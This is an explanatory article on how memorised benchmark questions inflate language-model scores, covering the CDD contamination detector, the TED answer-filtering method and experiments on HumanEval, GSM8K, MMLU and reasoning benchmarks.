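# Scoring language models that may have memorised the test: filtering out near-identical and duplicate answers before computing accuracy

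## How memorised test questions inflate a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a known answer or an automatic check, that researchers use to compare language models. A model's score is the share of questions it gets right. The comparison assumes that the questions are new to every model. But most benchmarks are public, and developers train models on much of the public web, so test questions and their solutions end up in the training data. A model that has memorised some of them scores higher than it would on new questions of the same kind.

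An evaluator can keep the benchmark and correct the score by having the model answer each question many times, discarding the answers that look recited, and computing accuracy on the rest. *Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang et al., 2024) introduced the best-known version of this method, TED (Trustworthy Evaluation via output Distribution). TED discards every answer that nearly matches the model's single most likely answer, keeps one copy of each remaining answer, and scores those. To judge the corrected score, a reader needs to know how the uncorrected one comes about.

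### Four benchmarks and their scoring

Most of the experiments on TED and its rivals ran on four benchmarks:

- HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote them by hand and gave each a few automatic tests that a correct program must pass.
- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues' *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), holds about 8,500 grade-school maths problems that take two to eight steps each; 1,319 of them form the test set.
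- MMLU has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected from free online sources.
- TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite a popular misconception as the answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, spread them over 38 categories such as health and law.

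All four benchmarks are old by the standards of the field, and the scores in the original papers are out of date. For example, the largest GPT-3 model got 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. Contamination researchers still use these benchmarks, presumably because they are familiar and take little compute to run.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which yields a single fixed text called the greedy answer. Sampling draws the token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature T before converting them into probabilities, so a lower T makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn. At T =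 0.7, for example, probabilities of 80% and 20% for two tokens become roughly 88% and 12%. Greedy decoding is the limit as T approaches 0, and evaluators usually call it temperature 0.

The greedy answer earns a mark of 1 or 0, and the benchmark score is the average mark. (MMLU in its original form needs no written answer at all; the evaluator takes whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability.) Sampled answers carry more information, because a model may solve the same question on some attempts and fail it on others. Chen and colleagues defined pass@k as the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c out of n samples are correct, they estimate it for each problem as

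pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and then average over the problems. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. So pass@1 is the share of correct samples, averaged over questions, and for a single question that share estimates the solve probability, the probability that one sampled answer is correct. Three of the HumanEval problems that Chen and colleagues print had solve probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for their 12-billion-parameter model Codex. A benchmark made of just those three would give a pass@1 of about 0.36.

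Greedy and sampled scores can move in opposite directions. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's training questions for up to 100 passes. The accuracy of its greedy answers on the test questions rose slowly throughout, but the chance that at least one of 100 sampled answers was correct peaked within the first few passes and then fell, because the model had become overconfident and its samples covered fewer of the possible solutions.

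### What counts as contamination

*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) sorts contamination into three forms. Exact contamination means that the training data contains copies of test questions, and semantic-level contamination means that it contains rewordings with the same meaning. Domain-level contamination means training on other questions from the same distribution, such as one half of a benchmark before testing on the other half. Dong and colleagues use "contamination" more narrowly, for test items that leak unchanged, translated, with added explanations, or with a different correct solution. Training on the same distribution is a borderline case because no test question has leaked, and practice on similar questions is also a legitimate way to prepare a model for a task.

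*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists several ways that test items reach the training data. Web scrapers collect the benchmark's own files. Blog posts and teaching materials reproduce the questions with worked solutions. Fine-tuning datasets include benchmark-like items, and some developers deliberately add test questions to improve their leaderboard ranking. MMLU's questions were also online before the benchmark existed.

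Direct counts of leaked items are rare because few developers publish their training data. Olmo 3's developers did, and Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of its post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates, which are training items that differ in wording from a test item but teach enough to solve it. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, both programming benchmarks. One training set also contained verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since fixed this error. No single standard filter for removing test items from training data caught more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates.

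The MBPP figure needs careful interpretation because almost any large body of code would contain duplicates of the benchmark's problems. The problems are as basic as flattening a nested list, and the definition of a duplicate also includes training items that pose a more general version of the task. This explanation is less convincing for the ZebraLogic copies.

### What a leak does to the score

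Dong and colleagues fine-tuned CodeLlama, Meta's code model from 2023, on the HumanEval problems mixed with 50,000 pieces of other code. They kept MBPP, a similar benchmark, out of the training data. With further training, the model kept improving on HumanEval, but its performance on MBPP stagnated and then got worse. Anyone who saw only the HumanEval results would have concluded that the model was getting better at programming.

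The size of the effect depends on how many times the model is trained on the leaked items. In one series of runs by the same researchers, pass@1 was 0.219 before the leak, 0.257 after one exposure, 0.553 after seven and 0.930 after twenty.

Training on leaked questions can also raise a model's score on questions that were not leaked. Chai and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on general instruction data plus a set of leaked questions, each appearing three times. They compared it with a clean model trained the same way without the leaked questions.

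| Test questions | TruthfulQA, clean model | TruthfulQA, contaminated model | MMLU, clean model | MMLU, contaminated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked, original wording | 28.7% | 97.6% | 45.1% | 89.2% |
| Leaked, reworded for the test | 24.9% | 97.1% | 43.4% | 87.5% |
| Same benchmark, not leaked | 26.9% | 86.1% | 40.6% | 47.5% |

Rewording the leaked questions barely changed the inflation. For questions that had not leaked, the gain shrank to 7 points on MMLU but stayed at 59 points on TruthfulQA. A likely reason is that a model can learn from a sample of TruthfulQA's questions that the popular answer is the wrong one. Spiesberger and colleagues also saw gains on questions outside the training set when they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but mostly did not rise on related benchmarks. Inflation therefore has at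 least two sources, recall of particular answers and familiarity with the benchmark's style. Looking for recited answers targets the first of these.

### The clean score and its stand-ins

The number that any adjustment tries to recover is the clean score, the accuracy that the clean model gets on the same benchmark. Chai and colleagues write the goal as

Perf(M(f_con), D) ≈ Perf(f_clean, D),

where D is the benchmark, f_con the contaminated model, f_clean its clean counterpart and M the adjustment. If the adjusted score ends up above the clean score, some memorised performance is still in it. If it ends up below, the adjustment has penalised the model for things it can do.

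For a model in actual use, nobody can look this number up, because the clean model does not exist. To build it, someone would have to find every leaked item, including reworded ones, in training data that the developer usually keeps private, remove them all and repeat the training run. Dong and colleagues judged it prohibitively expensive to train even their own, fairly small, test models from scratch on data guaranteed to be clean.

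Researchers therefore contaminate a model deliberately. They measure its score, train it on some of the test questions, apply the adjustment to the contaminated result, and check how close they get to the original score. Since they know exactly what leaked, they can also vary the amount of contamination.

The designs differ in which model they treat as clean. Dong and colleagues use the base model before any further training. They leaked HumanEval into two code models and GSM8K into two general ones, and varied the learning rate, the amount of other training text, the wording of the leaked items and the number of exposures, from 0 to 20. For every question they recorded one greedy answer and 50 samples at temperature 0.8. Because the contaminated model has also had extra training on other text, the gap between the two models is not purely the effect of the leak. Chai and colleagues avoid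 this problem by fine-tuning the clean model on the same number of examples, none of them from the benchmark.

In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) leaked 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and held back the other 659, so they could compare one model's results on leaked and unleaked questions. Their clean model had already practised on 660 questions from GSM8K's training split. Its score therefore already includes some of the benefit of knowing the format, and less of that benefit is mistaken for the effect of leakage. But the contaminated model still had an extra round of training that the clean one lacked.

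Staged leaks may be an easier test of an adjustment than real ones. The experiments use small open models and add the test questions late in training, often many times over, and such heavy, recent exposure probably leaves the clearest traces. In a real case, a question might turn up in a few scattered copies among trillions of tokens. The starting models may not be clean either. Dong and colleagues concede that theirs could already have been slightly contaminated, and Hou and colleagues included Pythia partly because anyone can check its public training corpus. An adjustment that fails on staged leaks is doubtful, but one that succeeds may still fail on real leaks.

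### Where to intervene

Memorised questions can be replaced with new ones, but *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that good questions are expensive to write, that they spread across the web soon after release, and that repeatedly changing a benchmark makes it hard to compare new models with old ones. Keeping the questions private slows their spread but makes it harder for outsiders to verify the scores.

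OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the reference fix or the exact problem text for some of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark released less than two years earlier. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

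Evaluators who keep the old benchmark can try to correct for memorisation in three ways. They can leave out questions that probably leaked, or reword the questions. They can alter the model's token probabilities or internal activations as it writes its answers. Or they can leave the questions and the model alone and filter the sampled answers afterwards, as TED does. Filtering needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on closed models that outsiders can reach only through an interface. However, it requires about fifty answers per question instead of one, and it assumes that recited answers are recognisable. Dong and colleagues rely on repetition to recognise them, assuming that a model sampled many times on a memorised question tends to produce nearly the same text, only a few token edits away from its greedy answer.

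## Measuring how concentrated a model's answers are

Dong and colleagues measure this repetition by peakedness, the share of a model's sampled answers to a question that nearly match its greedy answer. Their detector, CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution), flags a question as leaked when its peakedness is too high. TED makes the same comparison to decide which answers to discard, so if peakedness fails to identify memorised questions, TED is likely to leave the score inflated by them.

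### From fifty answers to one number

To measure peakedness, an evaluator collects the greedy answer and 50 samples at temperature 0.8, then computes the edit distance between each sample and the greedy answer. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. It is usually counted in characters, but Dong and colleagues count tokens. Suppose the greedy answer to a programming question ends in `return sum(x) / n`, and an otherwise identical sample ends in `return sum(x) // n + 1`. If "/", "//", "+" and "1" are single tokens, the distance is 3, because one token is substituted and two are inserted.

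A program finds the distance by working through the two texts from the start. Write a′ for text a without its first token, and b′ likewise. Then

ED(a, b) = ED(a′, b′) if the first tokens match,

ED(a, b) = 1 + min{ED(a′, b), ED(a, b′), ED(a′, b′)} if they differ,

and once one text has run out, the distance is the number of tokens left in the other. The three options in the second line correspond to a deletion, an insertion and a substitution.

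Edit distance compares wording and ignores meaning. Renaming a variable in six places puts a program six edits from the original, although it still does exactly the same thing. But a solution with one wrong digit in its final line may be a single edit from a correct one.

Peakedness counts the samples that are close enough:

Peak = (number of samples with ED(sample, greedy answer) ≤ α · l) / n,

where n is the number of samples, l is the length of the longest sample and α = 0.05. Dong and colleagues cap l at 100 tokens, so the allowance never exceeds 5 edits. Shorter answers get a smaller allowance. If the longest sample has 40 tokens, 2 edits are allowed, and below 20 tokens only exact copies of the greedy answer count.

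For example, suppose a question's longest sample has 140 tokens, so the cap applies and the allowance is 5 edits. Of the 50 samples, 12 are identical to the greedy answer, 6 are 1 to 4 edits away, 2 are exactly 5 edits away, and 30 are at least 9 edits away. Peakedness is (12 + 6 + 2) / 50 = 0.40. On another question, the longest sample has 40 tokens and the nearest sample is 3 edits from the greedy answer. Its peakedness is 0, although 3 edits would be within the allowance for the first question because its longest sample is longer.

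Dong and colleagues offer a rough calculation to show why near-copies suggest memorisation. If a model gives each token of an answer an average probability of 0.95, the chance of drawing the same 100 tokens again is about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. A model with such high token probabilities is already confident, so frequent repeats suggest something more than confidence. The argument is much weaker for short answers, since 0.95²⁰ is 36%. They also examined how a leak changed CodeLlama's answers on HumanEval. Before the leak, 0.35% of comparisons were exact matches, and a single exposure to the leaked problems made exact matches more than 20 times as common.

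### Why the greedy answer replaces the reference answer

Dong and colleagues compare the samples with the model's greedy answer. They had noticed that models copy more of their training text as exposure increases, so they take the greedy answer as the best available guess at whatever the model memorised. They first define the measure using the benchmark's reference answer, but drop that version because it assumes that the reference leaked word for word. A model that had memorised a translation or a different correct solution would keep repeating a text very different from the reference.

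The substitution also lets the evaluator work without the training data or a reference solution. Comparing all the samples with one another would too, but 50 samples form 1,225 pairs, while comparing each sample with the greedy answer takes only 50 comparisons. The drawback is that the measure depends on a single text. If a model has memorised two different solutions and produces each half of the time, at most half of its samples can count as close to the greedy answer.

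### CDD and the DetCon test set

CDD flags a question when its peakedness exceeds a threshold ξ, 0.01 by default. One sample out of 50 is a share of 0.02, so the default rule flags a question if at least one sample falls within the allowance. Dong and colleagues chose both α and ξ by intuition and later found that other values did somewhat better.

Dong and colleagues tested the detector on DetCon, a set of 2,224 tasks they built. Each task pairs one benchmark question with one model's answers to it, and the goal is to detect whether the model had trained on the question. The questions come from HumanEval and GSM8K, and the models are CodeLlama, CodeGen, Llama 2 and Bloom, all with about 7 billion parameters. The leaked cases use answers from the models they had deliberately contaminated by fine-tuning with low-rank adapters (LoRA), a method that saves compute by freezing the original weights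 and training small added matrices. The clean cases use the base models' answers.

They compared CDD with several other detectors. N-gram overlap finds runs of 13 tokens or characters that a test item shares with the training data. Embedding similarity compares texts by numerical representations of their meaning. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's tokens are on average under the model, so a low value suggests that the model was trained on the text. Min-k% Prob uses only the least probable k% of the tokens, which should be unusually probable if the text was in the training data. LLM Decontaminator uses another language model, here ChatGPT, to check whether a training text rewords a test item.

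The table gives each detector's accuracy and, where available, its AUC. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen leaked case above a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on both measures.

| Detector | Code, accuracy | Code, AUC | Maths, accuracy | Maths, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram overlap (tokens) | 0.541 | – | 0.656 | – |
| Embedding similarity | 0.524 | 0.571 | 0.592 | 0.668 |
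| Perplexity | 0.513 | 0.491 | 0.497 | 0.699 |
| Min-k% Prob | 0.563 | 0.565 | 0.527 | 0.698 |
| LLM Decontaminator | 0.535 | – | 0.509 | – |
| CDD | 0.715 | 0.761 | 0.706 | 0.846 |

CDD was clearly the best of the detectors, though it still got more than a quarter of the cases wrong. It also still worked well when the leaked test data had been reworded, while the other detectors did poorly.

However, DetCon's design probably makes CDD look more accurate than it is. The leaked cases come from fine-tuned models and the clean ones from models without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may narrow a model's answers to every question, leaked or not, so CDD could do well on DetCon by detecting fine-tuning rather than leakage. A stricter test is to identify which questions a single model trained on. This is also closer to the problem in scoring, because a contaminated model has usually seen only some of a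 benchmark's questions. The experiments in the rest of this section use the stricter test.

### Leaks that leave the answers varied

Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, fine-tuned three small Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, on GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. For GSM8K, Sela used 300 questions as ordinary training data, 100 as leaked questions and 100 as unseen questions for comparison. The training set contained 1, 5 or 10 copies of each leaked question. To vary how much of the model could change, Sela trained adapters of rank 8 (under 0.2% of the model's parameter count), adapters of rank 256 (4% to 6%) or all the weights. Sela set CDD's threshold to the value that gave the highest accuracy on the same questions used to evaluate it, so the results should show CDD at its best.

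These are the accuracies for the 410-million-parameter model after three passes (epochs) through the training set:

| What was trained | Copies | GSM8K, CDD | GSM8K, perplexity | HumanEval, CDD | HumanEval, perplexity | MATH, CDD | MATH, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-8 adapters | 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Rank-8 adapters | 5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
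| Rank-8 adapters | 10 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Rank-256 adapters | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rank-256 adapters | 5 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Rank-256 adapters | 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| All weights | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| All weights | 5 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| All weights | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

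With a single copy, CDD never scored above 0.53. It worked well only with ten copies (thirty exposures over three epochs), and only when the model had enough trainable weights. Perplexity detected the leak much earlier, and Min-k% Prob did about as well as perplexity.

CDD was responding to word-for-word recall, as the models' answers to one leaked GSM8K question show. Martha has 18 crayons, loses half of them and buys 20 more, which leaves her with 29. After training on ten copies of the question, the model with rank-8 adapters wrote in the style of GSM8K solutions, but its greedy answer was 42 and a sampled answer was 38. The fully trained model reproduced the reference solution word for word in both its greedy and sampled answers. Its peakedness averaged 0.34 across all the leaked GSM8K questions, compared with roughly 0 on the unseen ones. With rank-8 adapters, peakedness was about 0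 on both.

The models switched abruptly from varied answers to recited ones. Training the rank-8 adapters for 20 epochs instead of 3 raised CDD's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.51 to 0.92. Accuracy also rose with model size. With rank-256 adapters, ten copies and 20 epochs, it was 0.64 for the smallest model, 0.77 for the middle one and 0.93 for the largest. In the failed cases, Sela gained almost nothing by changing α, the temperature or the number of samples. Capacity and exposure don't explain every result, however. On MATH with ten copies, CDD did well with rank-256 adapters but no better than chance when all the weights were trainable. Sela has no firm explanation but mentions answer length as a possible factor. MATH solutions average 193 tokens, about twice as many as GSM8K's.

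These results do not apply directly to larger models. Rank-8 adapters have roughly 4 million trainable parameters on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 98,000 on the smallest Pythia. Sela thinks this explains why CDD did better in the original experiments. The difference in the clean cases may be another reason.

A model may also have seen a question without its score being inflated. Sela computed perplexity on the text of the question, so a low value shows that the model had seen the question, but the model may still be unable to solve it. Both of the rank-8 model's crayon answers were wrong. A detector should catch such a leak, but the leak hardly affects the score.

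### Real pretraining and reworded questions

In *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, a thesis at TU Wien, Mathis (2025) tested detectors on leaks that had occurred naturally, whereas Sela's were all staged. The thesis introduces MathCONTA, a set of 100 mathematics problems with solutions. Half of them appear verbatim in OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages. The other half are new to the models. Mathis wrote or adapted some, took others from German textbooks that are not online, and took the rest from posts that appeared after the models' training data ended. Both halves contain the same mix of word problems, contest problems and forum questions.

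Mathis ran CDD on four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, all trained on OpenWebMath. Tuned on 70 of the problems, CDD classified the other 30 with an accuracy of 0.48 across the four models. On two of the models, peakedness was 0 for both seen and new problems. The other detectors did little better, and the best of them, Min-k% Prob, reached 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.64). Perplexity-style measures had worked well on Sela's staged leaks, so real pretraining seems to leave much weaker signs than repeated fine-tuning, at least in models of this size.

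It may also inflate scores less. The four models solved 28% of the problems they had seen and 20% of the new ones. Every model did better on the problems it had seen, but the gap was not statistically significant, and some of it could come from a difference in difficulty, since the two halves contain different problems. Mathis found the gap only among the easier problems. The models solved almost none of the harder ones, whether or not the solution was in their training data.

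Reworded questions are a separate difficulty. The greedy answer was supposed to deal with them, and on DetCon it apparently did. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DVD*, got a different result. They had GPT-4o rewrite questions from Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from many disciplines) by replacing names and objects, moving the story to another setting, changing the numbers or rearranging the text. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the rewritten versions only. The models' accuracy on the original questions rose well above what it should have been. CDD barely noticed:

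| Training on reworded questions | Omni-MATH, AUC of CDD | SuperGPQA, AUC of CDD |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, 1 epoch | 0.49–0.51 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Low-rank adapters, 10 epochs | 0.50–0.51 | 0.52–0.60 |

The largest model had the highest figure, 0.60, after ten epochs, which fits Sela's finding that size and repetition make the answers collapse. Liang and colleagues propose their own detector, also called DVD, which measures how much the probabilities of an answer's least likely tokens vary between samples. Its AUC was between 0.67 and 0.77.

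Several differences could explain why CDD handled rewording on DetCon but failed here. Dong and colleagues trained for up to 20 epochs and took their clean cases from models without any fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues also rewrote the questions more drastically. Changing the numbers changes the answer, so a model that recited the memorised solution would get the original question wrong. It can still reuse the method, but may write it out in different words each time. Questions with new numbers are arguably just practice material, but training on them still makes a benchmark score misleading if it raises the score by more than it raises ability, and peakedness cannot detect this.

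### Reinforcement learning and long answers

Reasoning models write out their working, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts at each problem, a program checks the final results, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Test questions can leak into this stage too, in which case the model has no reference solution to copy but practises the question until its own solutions work.

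Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, built the first benchmark for leaks of this kind. Three of them had also worked on CDD. They leaked half of the 2024 and 2025 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, into a larger training set. In separate runs, they used two kinds of synthetic logic puzzle that could not have been in the pretraining data. CDD's average AUC was 0.51 on one 7-billion-parameter model and 0.50 on another, and it stayed between 0.49 and 0.53 across three reinforcement learning algorithms on a smaller model. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so single results such as an AUC of 0.57 on the 2024 questions are weak evidence, and the averages show no sign that CDD works here.

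Reinforcement learning does make answers more alike, but not in the way CDD measures. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, sampled 32 answers per question from a 7-billion-parameter model at several points during the training. The answers gradually converged on a few lines of reasoning, with the same algebraic steps but different wording around them. The answers fell into at most two groups for 45% of the questions in the training set, compared with 22% of unseen questions.

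Comparing samples with the greedy answer misses most of this concentration. If a model alternates between three routes to a solution, the greedy answer follows only one, and even samples on that route may be dozens of edits away from it. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare each sample with its nearest neighbour among the other samples, divide the edit distance by the length of the longer text, and average the ten smallest results. Across eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this method had an average AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for CDD.

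Part of that lead may come from differences in question difficulty. For the four publicly released models in the test, the unseen questions came from sources, including AIME and Omni-MATH, that were not used for the seen ones, and harder questions may produce more varied answers whether or not a model has trained on them. For the other four models, both groups were logic puzzles of the same type, and the new measure's AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, which suggests that the signal is real but uneven.

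The most relevant experiment for scoring measured both score inflation and contamination detection. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four finished reasoning models on half of the questions from six benchmarks, with worked reasoning included.

| Model | Average score before the leak | Average score after the leak | AUC of CDD |
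|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4% | 60.1% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4% | 57.1% | 0.50 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.5% | 47.3% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8% | 69.2% | 0.51 |

The scores rose by 3 to 12 points, and CDD performed at or near chance throughout. Wang and colleagues also found that later training can hide a leak from most detectors while leaving much of the score inflation in place.

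An AUC near 0.5 shows only that the leaked questions did not stand out from the unleaked ones. Peakedness could have risen on both, and Wang and colleagues did find that the models became more confident on similar unseen questions. They also drew only 8 samples per question, which makes the measure coarse. But high peakedness would require a model to repeat a long chain of reasoning almost word for word. Because the length is capped at 100, an answer of 5,000 tokens is allowed only 5 edits, the same as an answer of 100 tokens. An evaluator could compare just the first 100 tokens of each answer, as Sela did, but in a reasoning model these may do little more than restate the question.

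### What an undetected leak does to a filtered score

Low peakedness does not rule out contamination. In Sela's rank-8 runs, even questions that the model had seen thirty times had a peakedness of about 0. Some benchmark developers nevertheless treat low peakedness as evidence that a model has not seen the test. *KOCO-BENCH* (2026) introduces a coding benchmark and applies CDD to the models it evaluates. It reports an average contamination index of 0.005 on the test questions and presents this as strong evidence that nothing had leaked. The models' poor results on the benchmark are arguably better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working without agent software, solved about 6% of the tasks at the first attempt.

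TED has the same blind spot. Suppose a leak raises a model's probability of solving a question from 0.3 to 0.7, and the model words its solution differently every time. About 35 of 50 samples are then correct. If none is near the greedy answer and no two are identical, TED keeps all 50 and reports an accuracy of about 0.7. The filter can correct only the part of the inflation that comes with near-verbatim repetition. In the experiments so far, such repetition occurred with heavy exposure and fairly short answers, as in the HumanEval runs where CodeLlama was trained on the same problems up to twenty times.

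## The two filtering rules and how the score is computed

TED works from the same texts as CDD, but it filters the answers to every question instead of deciding whether the question leaked. For each question, Dong and colleagues take four steps:

1. Generate the greedy answer and draw 50 samples at temperature 0.8.
2. Discard every sample within 2 token edits of the greedy answer (the near-greedy filter).
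3. Where several samples have exactly the same text, keep only the first (duplicate removal).
4. Compute the ordinary metric on the samples that pass both rules.

In symbols, let S = {s₁, …, sₙ} be the samples, g the greedy answer and ED the edit distance in tokens. The two rules define two subsets of S:

S_e = {s ∈ S : ED(s, g) > τ}

S_r = {sᵢ ∈ S : sⱼ ≠ sᵢ for every j < i}

The score on question x is E(S_e ∩ S_r; x), where E is the metric. By default, τ = 2 and E is pass@1, so the score is the share of samples passing both filters that are correct. The greedy answer is used only for comparison and is not scored. The two rules can be applied in either order, because identical texts are equally far from the greedy answer, so the near-greedy filter keeps or drops all copies together.

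The near-greedy filter targets the text that the model most likely memorised. Duplicate removal targets other repeated texts in the output, which a clean model would rarely produce, so it can help when a model has memorised two different solutions. Suppose the model recites each solution in 25 of its 50 samples. The near-greedy filter removes all 25 copies of one, and duplicate removal cuts the 25 copies of the other to one. If that copy is correct, it is the only answer left and the question scores 1. Duplicate removal always keeps one copy of a recited answer, so it lowers the score only if some wrong answers also remain.

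Neither rule looks at correctness. When the greedy answer is wrong, the near-greedy filter discards wrong answers and the score can go up.

### A question with ten samples

Suppose a model gives ten sampled answers to one question, with five different texts among them. Text A is also the greedy answer.

| Text | Samples | Correct | Edits from the greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | yes | 0 |
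| B | 1 | yes | 2 |
| C | 2 | yes | more than 2 |
| D | 1 | no | more than 2 |
| E | 1 | no | more than 2 |

The score depends on which rules the evaluator applies:

| Rules applied | Samples left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | all ten | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Duplicate removal only | A, B, C, D, E | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Near-greedy filter only | C, C, D, E | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Both | C, D, E | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |

Both wrong answers remain in every version because each is unique and far from the greedy answer. Small differences in wording can also change the score. If B were three edits from the greedy answer instead of two, it would remain as well, and the score with both rules would be 2/4 instead of 1/3. Such changes are smaller with fifty samples, but a question may still have only a handful left after filtering.

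### Ten real answers to a HumanEval problem

HumanEval's problem 122 asks for a function that looks at the first k elements of a list and adds up those with at most two digits. The benchmark's own solution is one line:

`return sum(elem for elem in arr[:k] if len(str(elem)) <= 2)`

Dong and colleagues print ten answers that CodeLlama gave after seeing this solution twice in training. The table groups answers with identical text. The first text is taken as the greedy answer, and each variable name counts as one token.

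| Answer | Samples | Correct | Edits from the first text |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return sum(x for x in arr[:k] if len(str(x)) <= 2)` | 2 | yes | 0 |
| The same, with square brackets inside the sum | 2 | yes | 2 |
| The same as the first, with `a` for `x` | 1 | yes | 3 |
| The same as the first, with `e` for `x` | 1 | yes | 3 |
| With `e` for `x` and square brackets | 1 | yes | 5 |
| The first text after a comment on running time | 1 | yes | more than 5 |
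| A muddled version that tries to add whole lists | 1 | no | more than 5 |
| `return sum(arr[:k])` | 1 | no | more than 5 |

Eight of the ten answers are correct. TED discards the four samples in the top two rows and keeps the other six, of which four are correct, so the score falls from 0.80 to 0.67. The score would be the same if the greedy answer were the version with square brackets. The four correct answers that TED keeps are all the leaked one-line solution with a different variable name, extra brackets or a comment. The variable occurs three times in the line, so renaming it takes three edits, enough to pass the filter. Even a word-for-word copy of the leaked solution would pass, because it has `elem` where the greedy answer has `x`.

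Before the leak, CodeLlama's ten answers to this problem were all different and only one was correct. One used a helper function, one sorted the list unnecessarily, and one contained only comments. The leak seems to have raised the probability of solving the problem from roughly 0.1 to roughly 0.8, and the filter undid only a small part of that increase. Dong and colleagues chose this problem to illustrate how a leak changes the answers, and ten samples of one problem cannot show how well TED works on average.

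They also trained CodeLlama on a different correct solution to the same problem, a loop that adds the qualifying elements to a variable called `sum`. Five of the ten samples then reproduce the loop exactly. Two more are identical to each other and differ from the loop only in naming the variable `total`, which again takes three edits. The remaining three also keep a count of the qualifying elements, and two of these are wrong. If the loop is the greedy answer, TED discards its five copies and keeps one of the two `total` versions, so the score falls from 0.80 to 2/4 = 0.50. Here the filter catches the memorised loop even though it looks nothing like the benchmark's own solution.

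### Setting the threshold

The threshold τ is a fixed number of edits, whatever the length of the answer. Two edits are about 10% of the one-line solution above (roughly 20 tokens), but only 1% of a 193-token solution, the average length in MATH. A model can therefore recite almost all of a long answer, and the answer will still pass the filter if it has three small changes.

CDD and TED can disagree about the same sample because CDD's edit limit rises with length, up to 5, while TED's stays at 2. The limits match when the longest sample has 40 to 59 tokens. With longer answers, TED may keep samples that CDD counts as near-copies, including those that led CDD to flag the question. With shorter answers, TED may discard a sample that CDD does not count as a near-copy.

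Dong and colleagues tried values of τ from 0 to 4 on their contaminated models. A higher τ removed more of the inflation and slightly lowered the score of the uncontaminated model. The ten answers to problem 122 show where the effect comes from, using both rules and the leaked one-liner:

| τ | Different answers left | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
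| 3 or 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |

Moving from 2 to 3 matters most here because it catches the renamed variables.

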